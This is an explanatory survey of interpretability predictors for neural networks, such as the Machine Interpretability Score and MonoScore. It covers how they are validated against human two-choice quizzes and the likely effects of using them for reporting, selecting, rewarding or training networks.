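# Training neural networks against learned predictors of human interpretability judgments

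## Training a network to be judged interpretable

An image-recognition network turns the pixels of a picture into an answer, such as the name of the object in it, through many layers of arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the millions of numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights, by adjusting them until most of the answers are right. The engineers who ran the procedure usually cannot say what a given part of the network does. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that studies these parts and tries to explain them.

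Researchers have to ask people to find out whether an explanation has worked. For vision networks, they use a short quiz that measures how well a person understands what one part of a network responds to. More recently, they have also written programs, called interpretability predictors, that predict how people would do on the quiz. A predictor can score a whole network without recruiting participants, and an engineer could train a network to score well on it. Whether that network would be easier to understand is an open question, because the score might rise for other reasons.

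### Units and the images that explain them

People try to understand individual units of the target network, the network under study. In a convolutional network, which passes small pattern filters across the image, a unit is usually one channel, which is the output of one filter averaged over all positions. In other designs it may be a single neuron. The unit produces one number for each image, its activation. A unit with high activations only for dog snouts would be easy to describe, but many units respond to a mix of things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) mentions neurons that fire for both cellphones and rulers. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One remedy is a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a long list of directions (weighted combinations of neurons), only a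 few of which are active for any one image. Each direction can then serve as a unit.

People learn about a unit from its explanation images, the pictures that activate it most strongly or most weakly. The simplest way to get them is to run a large photo collection through the network, rank the photos by the unit's activation, and take those at the top and bottom. Another method, feature visualization, generates them with a program that starts from some image and changes the pixels step by step to raise the activation. Without constraints this tends to produce noise, so practitioners add some that keep the picture smooth and varied. Critics have asked whether the attractive results show what the network responds to or the effects of the constraints, and whether the published examples are typical.

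### The two-choice test

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tried to settle part of that argument by measurement. In the usual form of their test, one side of the screen shows a participant nine explanation images that strongly activate a unit, and the other side shows nine that weakly activate it. Between them are two new photographs, called query images, one from the top of the unit's activation ranking and one from the bottom. The participant has to pick the one that activates the unit strongly. For example, if the strong images all show fine stripes, the weak ones show clouds, and the queries are a zebra and a bowl of soup, the zebra is the easy choice. A participant who gets many such questions right has presumably worked out that the unit has to do with stripes.

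Psychologists call this a two-alternative forced choice, or 2AFC. Guessing is correct 50% of the time. A unit's Human Interpretability Score (HIS) is the share of answers about it that are correct. The name comes from *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024).

In the first experiment, ten people answered questions about Inception V1, an older image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. They were right 82% of the time with synthesized explanation images and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. Their correct answers were also nearly four seconds faster with the photographs. Without any explanation images, they did little better than guess. A second experiment with 23 people repeated the result and found no significant difference between experts and lay participants,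 so later studies could recruit crowd workers.

The test is lenient by construction. Its designers wanted an upper bound on how much the images can help, so they took the query images from the extremes of the ranking. A unit's behaviour on the ordinary photographs in between, which make up most of the ranking, hardly affects the result.

### Understandable, judged understandable, predicted to be judged understandable

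Saying that a unit is understandable, that people judge it understandable, and that a predictor gives it a high score may sound alike, but one can be true when another is false. A unit is understandable if a person could learn what it responds to and then predict its behaviour on ordinary images as well as extreme ones. People's judgments of the unit show in their stated confidence or in their answers to 2AFC questions. A high score means only that the predictor's output is a forecast that people will judge the unit understandable.

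People can be confident that they understand a unit when they don't. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the 2AFC test with two harder tasks. Participants either clicked on the spot in a new image where they thought a unit was active, or described in their own words what the unit represents. Of the six networks tested, people writing descriptions were most confident about DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model trained without labels. But DINOv2 came last in the clicking task and in how well different people's descriptions agreed.

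Correct 2AFC answers are better evidence, but they can also mislead. In a control experiment, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating explanation images with images from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th of 50,000. These carry almost no information about what the unit responds to, so accuracy should have dropped to 50%. It was 60.0% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a newer design that processes an image as a grid of patches). Participants were probably answering by elimination. The weakly activating images were still on the screen, so a participant who saw that one query resembled them could choose the other without knowing what the unit responds to. Part of a high HIS may therefore reflect knowledge of what a unit ignores, and the size of that part differs between networks.

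A score proposed by Pach and colleagues, which later work calls MonoScore, clearly shows the gap between human judgment and prediction. It is the average similarity between pairs of images, as measured by a separate, pre-trained network, with more weight on pairs in which both images strongly activate the unit. So a unit scores high when the images that activate it most strongly are similar to one another. Pach and colleagues showed 71 crowd workers pairs of image sets and asked which set was more focused on a single thing. The score agreed with the majority answer in 79% of cases. Agreement was only 55.7%, close to chance, when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose to 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score can therefore separate clear units from very unclear ones, but it is much less reliable for judging whether the small improvements made during training are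 real.

### Why train for it at all

A training loss is a number that measures how badly a network is doing at present. For a classifier it is large when the network gives little probability to the right label. At each step the training procedure works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. An engineer who cares about something besides correct labels can add a second term:

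total loss = task loss + λ × (1 − average predicted interpretability)

The factor λ sets how much the second term counts. Training with this term is direct optimization, which means changing a network specifically to improve a given score. The procedure favors any change in the weights that easily raises the score, whether or not the change improves what the score is meant to measure.

People cannot supply that second term themselves at the pace training requires. GoogLeNet has roughly seven thousand units, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, estimated that testing all of them would take more than 200,000 human responses and about $25,000. Repeating that test after each of a hundred passes through the training data would cost $2.5 million, and a single pass contains thousands of weight updates. Lage, Ross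 and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, did optimize models directly against human responses, with an algorithm that minimized the number of user studies. Most earlier work had relied on simple proxies such as sparsity, and they found tentative evidence that the best proxy varies between datasets.

All this would matter less if networks became easier to interpret as they and their training sets grew. There was reason to hope they would, since a larger network has more units and might give each feature its own, and networks trained on more data make errors more like those of people. The 2023 study tested this on nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, with training sets from one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowd workers answered questions about 767 units. With photographs as explanations, they answered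 around 80% correctly for every network, and no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, by then almost a decade old. Scores fell steeply when Zimmermann and colleagues took the query images from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top, and the units that had scored best on the easy questions did not reliably stay ahead.

The elimination problem casts some doubt on the small differences between networks in that study. ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but the order reversed once Colin and colleagues subtracted each network's own baseline. The broader finding has held up better. Their 2026 study used sparse-autoencoder directions and tasks that cannot be solved by elimination. All four foundation models (large models pre-trained for general use) were less interpretable than an ordinary supervised network of the same size. The study found no significant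 correlation between interpretability and performance on any of three vision tasks. With only six networks, this is weak evidence that no relationship exists, but it does not support the idea that better-performing models are more interpretable.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel concluded from their results that getting interpretable units will require optimizing for interpretability explicitly. They released the human responses they had collected as a dataset, ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI), so that others could build a predictor of interpretability judgments to use in that optimization.

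### What anyone has tried

An automated predictor of the HIS, the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), followed a year later. It has the most thorough validation against human answers of any score of its kind. The paper that introduced it opens with the remark that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize", and Zimmermann and colleagues listed a version suitable for gradient-based training among the valuable next steps. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have trained a network against the MIS.

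The closest work trains networks to score higher on MonoScore. In *MonoLoss*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a way to compute the score in one pass over the images instead of comparing every pair, which made it fast enough to use during training. In their timing test, it added about 4% to the time for each pass through the data. They used one minus the average score as an extra loss term, both for training sparse autoencoders and for fine-tuning ResNet-50 and the image-and-text model CLIP. MonoScore rose for most autoencoder directions. Class purity, the share of a direction's activating images that belong to its most common class, also rose, in the best case from 0.152 to 0.723. Accuracy on ImageNet, the standard photo-classification benchmark, did not fall and rose by up to 0.6%.

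The purity result is encouraging because purity was not the training objective, but it depends on dataset labels, not on anyone's understanding. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues compared their autoencoders on reconstruction quality, MonoScore and purity, and also looked through example images. None of these measures is a 2AFC test with new participants, so it remains unknown how much easier the units became for people to interpret. *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which pre-trained vision models were fine-tuned to maximize a different interpretability score, based on how much information an interpretation loses.

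An older example comes from outside neural networks. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) collected 334 responses to a survey about mathematical formulas, with questions such as which of four numbers is closest to a formula's output. They fitted a simple predictor to the answers and used it to steer an evolutionary search for formulas that were both accurate and readable. The search did at least as well as one that only kept formulas short, and Virgolin and colleagues call the results "arguably more interpretable". But the predictor uses only a formula's length, its number of operations, its number of operations beyond basic arithmetic, and how deeply those are nested, so two formulas that match on these measures get the same score even if one is far harder to read.

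So the case for or against training on the MIS has to rest on precedent. The closest precedent is the perceptual metric, a function that estimates how good an image looks to people or how similar two images look. Engineers have long used such metrics as training objectives, and people have then looked at the results. The MIS is itself built on an image similarity metric, but the comparison is imperfect. In the image work, the procedure changes a picture and people judge that picture. Training on the MIS changes a network, which people judge through a handful of images that its own activations select. The precedent can therefore show which failures are possible, but not how often they would occur in networks.

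### An invented case

Suppose a team has a vision network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. Its units have an average predicted score of 0.85, meaning the predictor estimates that people would answer about 85% of 2AFC questions correctly. The team adds the score to the training loss and trains the network further. The network sorts photographs as accurately as before, and its average score rises to 0.97. That would be well above the range Zimmermann and colleagues found when they scored 835 vision models with the MIS, where the averages ran from about 0.80 to 0.91.

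The team cannot tell from the 0.97 what has changed inside the network. Units that used to respond to both cellphones and rulers may now respond to only one of them, so that a newcomer could learn what they do in a minute. Or the units may be as mixed as before, and training may have changed only which photographs land at the two ends of each ranking, which are the ones the predictor uses. In that case, people might do better on the quiz without understanding more, or they might still get 85% right.

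## Building a predictor of human interpretability judgments

The 0.97 in the invented case would come from a short calculation of how similar certain photographs look. The MIS has one adjustable number of its own, which its designers set so that scores cover roughly the same range as human results. Nearly all its other information about human judgment comes from DreamSim, an image similarity function that other researchers had tuned on people's choices for a different purpose.

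### The human answers

The IMI dataset contains the quiz answers that Zimmermann and colleagues collected for their 2023 comparison of nine networks. They sampled about 84 units from each network by picking a random layer and then a random unit within it, so that later layers, which usually have more units, wouldn't dominate the sample. Each crowd worker had to pass at least five practice questions and then answered 40 real ones, with five obvious questions mixed in to catch people who weren't paying attention. They recruited workers until 63 per network had passed the checks, so each unit has answers from 30 different people.

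Each record contains the worker's choice, confidence rating on a three-point scale and reaction time. The dataset also includes the images shown to workers. It has more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, but only 76,000 passed every quality check. Most of the others came from workers who failed the practice or catch questions, or who answered implausibly fast or slowly. Zimmermann and colleagues treat the 76,000 as the main dataset and supply the rest for debugging.

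Thirty answers give only a rough estimate of how interpretable a single unit is. If people would get 80% of questions about a unit right in the long run, a score based on 30 answers has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The dataset is still useful for building a predictor because units within one network differ by much more than that.

Zimmermann and colleagues tried two simple predictors on these data. The first was how concentrated a unit's activation is in one spot of the image, on the idea that concentration makes it easier for a person to see what set the unit off. The second was sparsity, on the idea that a unit active for very few images probably responds to something specific. Neither was reliably related to the human scores. Both use only the pattern of a unit's activations, which participants in the quiz don't see because they are shown only pictures.

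### From similarities to a score

The MIS is computed from the images. A fixed rule replaces the participant and chooses the query image that looks more like the strongly activating explanation images and less like the weakly activating ones.

To set up the questions for a unit, a program runs the ImageNet training set, more than a million photographs, through the target network. It keeps the 200 photographs with the highest activation and the 200 with the lowest. In each group, the 180 most extreme become explanation images and the other 20 become queries, which is enough for 20 tasks with the same layout as the human quiz.

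Let E+ be the nine strong explanation images in a task and E− the nine weak ones, and let q+ and q− be the strongly and weakly activating queries. For any query q and set of images E, define

s(q, E) = the average similarity between q and the images in E.

The next step is to work out, for each query, how much closer it is to the strong images than to the weak ones:

Δ+ = s(q+, E+) − s(q+, E−)

Δ− = s(q−, E+) − s(q−, E−)

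If the unit is easy to read from its images, Δ+ should be large and Δ− should be small or negative. The difference between them becomes a probability of answering correctly:

p = σ((Δ+ − Δ−) / 0.16), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with zero becoming 0.5. The unit's MIS is the average of p over its 20 tasks.

In the earlier example of stripes and clouds, the similarities for the zebra and the soup might be as follows.

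| Query | Average similarity to strong images | Average similarity to weak images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra (q+) | 0.55 | 0.25 | Δ+ = 0.30 |
| Soup (q−) | 0.25 | 0.35 | Δ− = −0.10 |

The two differences are 0.40 apart. Dividing by 0.16 gives 2.5, and σ(2.5) is about 0.92, so the predicted chance of a correct answer on this task is 92%.

In the published formula, Zimmermann and colleagues multiply by the constant, 0.16, but they must have divided by it to get their results. The similarities are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so Δ+ − Δ− can never exceed 4. Multiplying by 0.16 would therefore give a probability of at most about 0.65, yet they report averages of 0.99 for the best units. They chose the constant using a random 5% of the annotated units, to bring the scores into the same range as the human ones.

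The formula also converts a change in score into a change in similarity. If all tasks were alike, a score of 0.85 would correspond to a difference of about 0.28 between Δ+ and Δ−, and a score of 0.97 to about 0.56, so the invented team's network would have doubled the difference.

The formula gives the same probability whichever query supplies the gap. Suppose the strong images have nothing in common, so the first query is no closer to them than to the weak images and Δ+ is zero. If the weak images all show clouds and the second query is another cloud, with similarities of 0.25 to the strong set and 0.65 to the weak set, then Δ− is −0.40 and the predicted probability is again 0.92. Colin and colleagues found that people can also answer by elimination, so the score can accurately predict the quiz result and still be high for a unit whose strong images explain nothing.

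On average, scoring every unit in a network takes less than an hour on one graphics processor. Most of that time is spent running the photographs through the network, because the program can compute each photograph's DreamSim features once and reuse them for every unit.

### The similarity function inside the score

In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which images people find alike when the images differ in pose, layout or object shape. Older perceptual metrics such as LPIPS and DISTS work on pixels and small patches, and miss many of these differences.

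Fu and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 triplets, each with a reference picture and two variations on it, all from the same short prompt. Crowd workers picked the variation that looked more like the reference. Voting ran for ten rounds, and a triplet advanced only if all its votes so far agreed. The researchers kept the 20,019 triplets with at least six unanimous votes, which had about seven votes each.

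DreamSim joins the outputs of three pre-trained vision networks: DINO (a predecessor of DINOv2), CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. Each network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the joined lists act as the image's coordinates. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their coordinates. To bring this closer to human judgment, Fu and colleagues trained the combination with the loss

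loss = max(0, 0.05 − (distance to the rejected image − distance to the chosen image)),

where the distances run from the reference picture and equal one minus the similarity. The loss is zero once the variation people chose is closer to the reference than the other one by at least 0.05. Training adjusted only about 0.67% of the weights of each network, through a technique called low-rank adaptation, which did better than adjusting all of them.

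On test triplets from the dataset, DreamSim made the same choice as people 96.16% of the time, compared with about 90% for DINO without the tuning. DreamSim's figure is high partly because the filtering kept only triplets on which people all agreed, about a fifth of the total. The images in each tuning triplet come from one prompt and show the same kind of thing, while the MIS may have to compare a zebra with a cloud.

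Fu and colleagues also altered images to find out what DreamSim depends on. It was fairly robust to flipping the reference image, but less so to removing color, shading or structure. Removing the foreground hurt its accuracy more than removing the background, so for a unit that responds to something usually in the background, such as grass or sky, the MIS may not reflect a pattern that a participant would notice.

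### How well it predicts people

Across the units in IMI, the MIS correlates at 0.80 with people's actual scores (the HIS). Even a perfect predictor would fall short of 1, because an HIS based on 30 answers is noisy. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated that noise by drawing 30 random right-or-wrong answers per unit, and estimated that the highest correlation to expect is about 0.82. It would therefore be hard to show with IMI that another predictor is better than the MIS, and they note that judging future improvements may require more human answers.

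Overfitting is unlikely to explain the result. The fitted constant stretches or compresses the scores but has little effect on how the units rank, so the correlation depends mainly on DreamSim. Replacing DreamSim with LPIPS lowered the per-unit correlation to 0.50, and with DISTS it was 0.70.

The correlation of 0.98 between average scores for whole networks is weaker evidence than the results for single units. LPIPS and DISTS do about as well on the network averages, although both are clearly worse at judging single units. The comparison also covers 14 conditions from nine networks, because the human study tested two of the networks at several difficulty levels. At the easiest level, people scored around 80% on every network, so much of the variation in scores that produces the 0.98 probably comes from the conditions with harder query images.

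The most convincing test used new human data. Zimmermann and colleagues scored all the units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 not yet tested on people, and picked the 42 with the highest and the 42 with the lowest MIS in each network. The top groups had an average MIS of 0.99, and the bottom groups averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They then tested 236 crowd workers on these units. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with the randomly chosen IMI units in between, and their accuracy was close to the predictions. The correlation for the new units was 0.85. This is higher than 0.80, perhaps partly because very good and very bad units are easier to tell apart than typical ones.

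The score also transferred to explanations that used synthesized feature visualizations instead of photographs. With the constant left at 0.16, the correlation across networks was 0.95. A unit can still have a different MIS for feature visualizations than for photographs.

### Untrained, early and accurate networks

Because the MIS is quick to compute, Zimmermann and colleagues could track it throughout a network's training. They trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and computed the average MIS after each one. Before training, when the weights were still random, the average was already above the chance level of 0.5. The explanation images suggested that this was because many of the units depended heavily on color.

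The predictor may be right about this. If a unit's strong images are all orange and its weak images are all blue, a participant could also answer the quiz correctly. But Zimmermann and colleagues report no human test of the untrained units, so we don't know whether people would do as well as the score predicts. Even if they would, an untrained network has learned nothing yet, so its units can be easy to describe without doing anything useful for the task.

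During the first epoch the average rose to around 0.93, mostly because of the later layers. It then declined over the rest of training while the network became more accurate. The early peak is higher than the average of any of the 835 finished networks in their survey. They hypothesize that a network can improve fastest at first by learning very simple detectors for colors or basic shapes, which people recognize easily. For example, a lot of blue in an image makes a fish somewhat more likely. Later in training, more complex detectors that are harder to read replace them. Example images from units whose scores fell sharply fit this hypothesis but do not prove it.

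The survey shows a similar pattern between networks. Those with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to have a lower average MIS, with a correlation of about −0.5. If this reflects a real conflict, a loss term that rewards a high MIS would push the network back towards simple features and reduce its accuracy. But the conflict may be avoidable. The networks in the survey differ in many other ways, and Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues raised a related score by fine-tuning without losing accuracy.

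The averages differ between networks mainly because of their worst units. The best units score around 0.95 in almost every network, but some networks have a distinct group of units with scores just above 0.5, which people would hardly be able to interpret. Improving these units would raise the average the most.

The survey reasonably leaves out any unit whose activation varies by less than 10^(−8) over the entire ImageNet training set, because such a unit has no behaviour to understand. These units make up more than 1% of the units in 89 of the networks, and more than 5% in 22. Leaving them out does little harm in a survey of finished networks. But if the same average were a training target, silencing a confusing unit would raise it without making the rest of the network any easier to understand.

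### The counterpart for language models

Researchers have also built automated interpretability scores for units in language models. These scores are computed differently from the MIS, because a language model can describe a unit in words. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) divides the usual procedure into three stages. First, a language model reads passages that activate the unit and writes a short description of what they share. Then a language model uses the description to make predictions about other passages, and the accuracy of those predictions is the unit's score. Finally, the scores of many units are averaged.

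OpenAI introduced the approach in 2023 with a version called simulation, in which the model predicts how strongly the unit responds to each token (a word or piece of a word). The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The research group EleutherAI later made scoring about 150 times cheaper by using open models and a simpler task called detection, in which the model judges whether a passage activates the unit. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are highlighted, and the model judges whether those are the ones that activate the unit.

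All of these scores mix the clarity of a unit with the quality of its description, so a clear unit with a poor description gets a low score. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed the description. They showed people and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet five passages, four that activate a sparse-autoencoder direction and one that does not, and asked which was the intruder. On 56 directions from a small language model, human accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 20% for guessing, and the rank correlation between human and Claude scores was 0.85. The people were the researchers themselves, and they saw only 10 to 20 questions for each direction. They mostly found the directions easier than Claude did, which is some reassurance that Claude was not picking up patterns invisible to people.

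Paulo and Belrose also tested a text version of the MIS, which measures whether a new passage is closer to the activating passages than to the others. It correlated with the human scores at only 0.48. They suspect the cause is the small model that computed the similarities, which compares whole passages and has trouble isolating the one token that matters. The predictor depends on the quality of its similarity function, as the image version does on LPIPS.

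In more recent comparisons, automated judgments mostly agreed with human ones. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers who could not see the automated scores judged whether the descriptions of 40 units were plausible. The automated pass-or-fail decision matched one researcher's judgment on 38 units and the other's on 37, and the two researchers agreed with each other on 37. In *C²R* (2026), a method for training sparse autoencoders, the language model judge matched human answers 97.3% of the time, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.74 with human scores. This could happen if most of the answers are easy and the few hard ones determine how the units rank.

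Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a result in language models similar to the one for the untrained ResNet-50. They trained sparse autoencoders on models of up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. The fuzzing scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. Scores fell to near chance when they fed the model random noise in place of each token, so the test was not simply too easy. Directions from the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. These directions are easy to describe, as color is for an untrained vision network, but they are also trivial, which the score does not measure.

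A high score may not even require reading the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website that collects descriptions of language-model units. In the GPT-2 results, passages that did not activate the unit had an average of 3.6 highlighted tokens, against 1.9 for those that did. Chen wrote a rule that is given the number of highlights in the non-activating passages and answers "yes" whenever a passage has a different number. The rule was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the descriptions.

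The flaw does not show that the language models relied on the telltale highlights. When Chen removed the highlights and reran one of the models, its accuracy hardly changed, and Chen does not claim that published rankings of units are wrong. But a high score of this kind is poor evidence that a description is good unless researchers also report how well a rule can score without the description.

### Units the validation did not include

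In tests of the MIS, people have judged only units from networks trained without regard to the score. Most of these units were chosen at random. One experiment instead used the highest- and lowest-scoring units, and the predictions remained accurate. Picking the top 42 out of thousands is a mild form of optimization, but it only selects among units that ordinary training produced.

In such networks, when DreamSim rates the images that most strongly activate a unit as alike, people can usually see what they have in common. The correlation of 0.80 measures how reliable this link is for units that were not optimized for DreamSim's ratings. Training on the score would optimize every unit for those ratings at once, over thousands of updates, and could produce units unlike any in IMI. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing for the score might encourage "models that ace our metric"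 but remain hard to understand, and that people might then trust such networks more than they should.

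## Using the score: measurement, selection or training loss

An engineer can report a network's MIS or use it to choose between networks, reward changes during a search, or train the network directly. The more strongly a use favors high scores, the less the existing human tests of the MIS support that use.

| Use | What the score does | How often the engineer computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Describes a finished network | Once |
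| Selection | Determines which finished network to keep | Once for each candidate |
| Reward | Determines which trial changes to keep or reinforce | Thousands of times |
| Loss | Gives a direction of change for every weight | At every training step, in a simplified form |

### Reporting the score

Scoring a whole network to report the result takes less than an hour on one graphics processor. Reporting also leaves the score as accurate as it was before, because the network isn't trained to raise it. But reporting does not make the network easier to understand. To do that, the engineer has to change the network in some other way and then use a score to check whether the change helped.

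Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did this by changing a language model's architecture. Their five-layer model was trained on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but for each token only the eight with the highest activations pass on their output. The idea is that a neuron that contributes so rarely will have to specialize.

The researchers had the language model GPT-4o-mini describe 100 randomly chosen neurons and scored the descriptions by detection, using 20 passages per neuron. Average accuracy was 0.866 for the sparse model, compared with 0.605 for a dense model that predicts text equally well and 0.5 for guessing. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one reached 0.667, so most of the gain comes from sparsity rather than size.

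Training did not use this score, and Korznikov and colleagues chose the model for its sparsity and low share of inactive neurons rather than its score, so there is no special reason to distrust it. However, the human evidence covers only 20 neurons. The researchers looked at examples for each one and found a specific concept behind it. The sparse model also needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model that matched its predictions. Sparsity does not guarantee interpretable neurons, either. An earlier design called SoLU lowered the neurons' average activity, and its inventors warned that this can hide a neuron's mixed responses without removing them.

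*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) examined how training settings affect the interpretability of vision networks, using automated measures that its authors had compared with human judgments. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, made concepts clearer but also more redundant. Adding a sparsity loss improved interpretability overall. This is more encouraging than the IMI data, in which sparser units were no easier for people to understand. But the IMI units came from networks that had not been trained to be sparse, and the sparsity loss improved the automated measures, which are not direct human judgments.

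### Choosing among finished networks

An engineer who tries several training settings and keeps the one with the best score is using the score for selection. Most of the computation goes into training the candidate networks. Scoring all 835 networks in the MIS survey would take less than five weeks on one graphics processor.

An advantage of selection is that every candidate comes from ordinary training, so its units should resemble those that people have tested, including some with very high scores. But an engineer can choose only from what ordinary training produces. The best average in the survey was about 0.91, so the hypothetical team could not have reached 0.97 by selection.

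Lage and colleagues selected models using human responses instead of a predictor. For each of several datasets, they trained 500 decision trees, which classify an example through a series of simple tests, and considered only those above a set accuracy. They then measured how long people took to work out a tree's answer for a given example, and looked for the tree with the shortest time.

Testing every tree would have been too expensive, so a statistical model predicted the times for untested trees from the times for similar ones. At each step, the researchers tested the tree with the lowest value of

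predicted time − uncertainty of the prediction.

The search favors trees that look promising and trees we know little about. Over ten steps, response times fell to about the level of the trees that score best on simple measures such as length. Practice explains little of this drop, since one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster.

The kind of tree that people could use most quickly depended on the task. The selection led to trees with few nodes and short paths for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and to trees that use few features for predicting income. Lage and colleagues also ran simulations in which one simple measure stood in for true interpretability while the selection used another. The best model by the first measure could then rank far down the list. Computing the right measure on a small sample of examples could work better than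 computing the wrong one precisely.

These results suggest using the MIS to shortlist networks and then testing people on a sample of units from each. The earlier estimate of $25,000 for all of GoogLeNet's units is about 12 cents an answer. At that rate, 30 answers on each of 84 units would cost about $300 per network. The answers would have to come from enough people, though. In a pilot study with crowd workers, Lage and colleagues found that response times varied too much between people for their method to be affordable, so they instead used machine learning researchers who each took all the quizzes in a run.

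### Rewarding a higher score

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those with high rewards. Evolutionary search similarly generates many candidates, keeps those with the best scores, and varies them to produce the next generation. Both methods need only the score, so an engineer could use the MIS unchanged.

A search would need a great many trials because a single number gives little information about which of GoogLeNet's 6.8 million weights to change. At up to an hour each, ten thousand trials could take more than a year on one graphics processor.

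Mathematical formulas are much smaller than networks, and researchers have twice searched for interpretable ones with a predictor fitted to human answers. In the 2020 study, Virgolin and colleagues combined 2,672 survey answers into 73 data points. Each was the share of correct answers for one type of formula, multiplied by the respondents' average confidence. The fitted predictor was

predicted interpretability = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n − 3.4m − 4.5c,

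where ℓ is the formula's length, n is its number of operations, m is the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic, and c is how many of those follow one another in a nested chain. It explained about half of the variation in data points left out of the fitting.

Adding one more variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, while putting an expression inside a sine lowers it by at least 4.1, so the search would favor a slightly longer sum over a sine. The search ran for 100 generations with a population of 1,000 formulas. Compared with a search that only kept formulas short, it often found slightly longer ones with fewer sines, logarithms and similar operations. Virgolin and colleagues inspected examples and judged the most complex ones at least as easy to interpret as those from the other search. They did not have new participants rate the formulas, and they acknowledge that length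 alone is a simplistic baseline.

The follow-up, *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021), did include a human test, and it also kept updating the predictor while the search ran. On a web page, 61 engineering students each compared two formulas at a time and chose the more interpretable one. A small neural network learned from their answers, and its predictions steered the search. The program chose the formulas with the least certain predictions for the students to compare. These formulas came from the current search, so the predictor kept receiving answers about the kind of formula the search was producing.

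After about ten minutes, each student compared formulas from that search with similarly accurate ones from other searches, without knowing which were which. On a housing-price task, students preferred the new formulas by almost 15% over those found with the 2020 predictor and by 20% over those found by minimizing length. On a credit-approval task, they preferred the new formulas by 10% over the 2020 predictor's, but preferred the length-only formulas to the new ones by about 7%. These figures are for the more complex formulas. For simpler ones, the choice of search hardly mattered. Prediction errors were slightly higher with the personal predictors.

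The preference, which Virgolin and colleagues call "only marginal", is rare evidence that people can prefer the result of optimizing a learned interpretability predictor. But the judges were the same students whose answers had trained the predictors, and the experiment cannot separate the benefit of updating a predictor during the search from the benefit of fitting it to one person. The students' predictors mostly ranked formulas alike and were closer on average to one another than to the 2020 predictor, though some pairs differed strongly.

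### Putting the score in the loss

Adding the score to the training loss is the most direct form of what Zimmermann and colleagues proposed when they released IMI. Training would then use the gradient, the list of each weight's effect on the loss. One calculation gives the whole list, so this approach needs far fewer trials than a search. But it requires a gradient of the score, and the MIS does not have a useful one.

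The reason is that the target network affects the MIS only through the order in which a unit ranks the photographs, which determines the 200 at each end. The similarities come from DreamSim, not the target network. Suppose the 200th photograph has an activation of 4.02 and the 201st has 4.00. If a small change in the weights lowers the 4.02 to 4.01, the order and the score stay the same. If it lowers the 4.02 to 3.99, the two photographs change places and the score jumps. The score is therefore constant except at these jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

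The sparse transformer also selects the largest activations, but it avoids this problem by passing on their values, so a small change in a weight still changes the output a little. The MIS uses the activations only to rank the photographs.

Training therefore needs the smooth substitute that the designers of the MIS left for future work. A standard way to build one would be to give every photograph a weight instead of selecting a few. If photograph i has activation aᵢ, its weight could be

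wᵢ = exp(aᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ / τ),

where the sum runs over all the photographs and τ is a positive constant. The average similarity between a query q and the strong images then becomes a weighted average over all photographs xᵢ:

S(q) = Σᵢ wᵢ s(q, xᵢ).

The weak images would need the same formula with the sign of the activations reversed, and the choice of queries would need similar treatment. For a fixed query, the gradient with respect to one activation is

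∂S/∂aᵢ = (wᵢ / τ) × (s(q, xᵢ) − S(q)).

Increasing this term raises a unit's activation for photographs whose DreamSim similarity to the query is above average and lowers it for the others, so the gradient changes the ranking of the photographs according to DreamSim.

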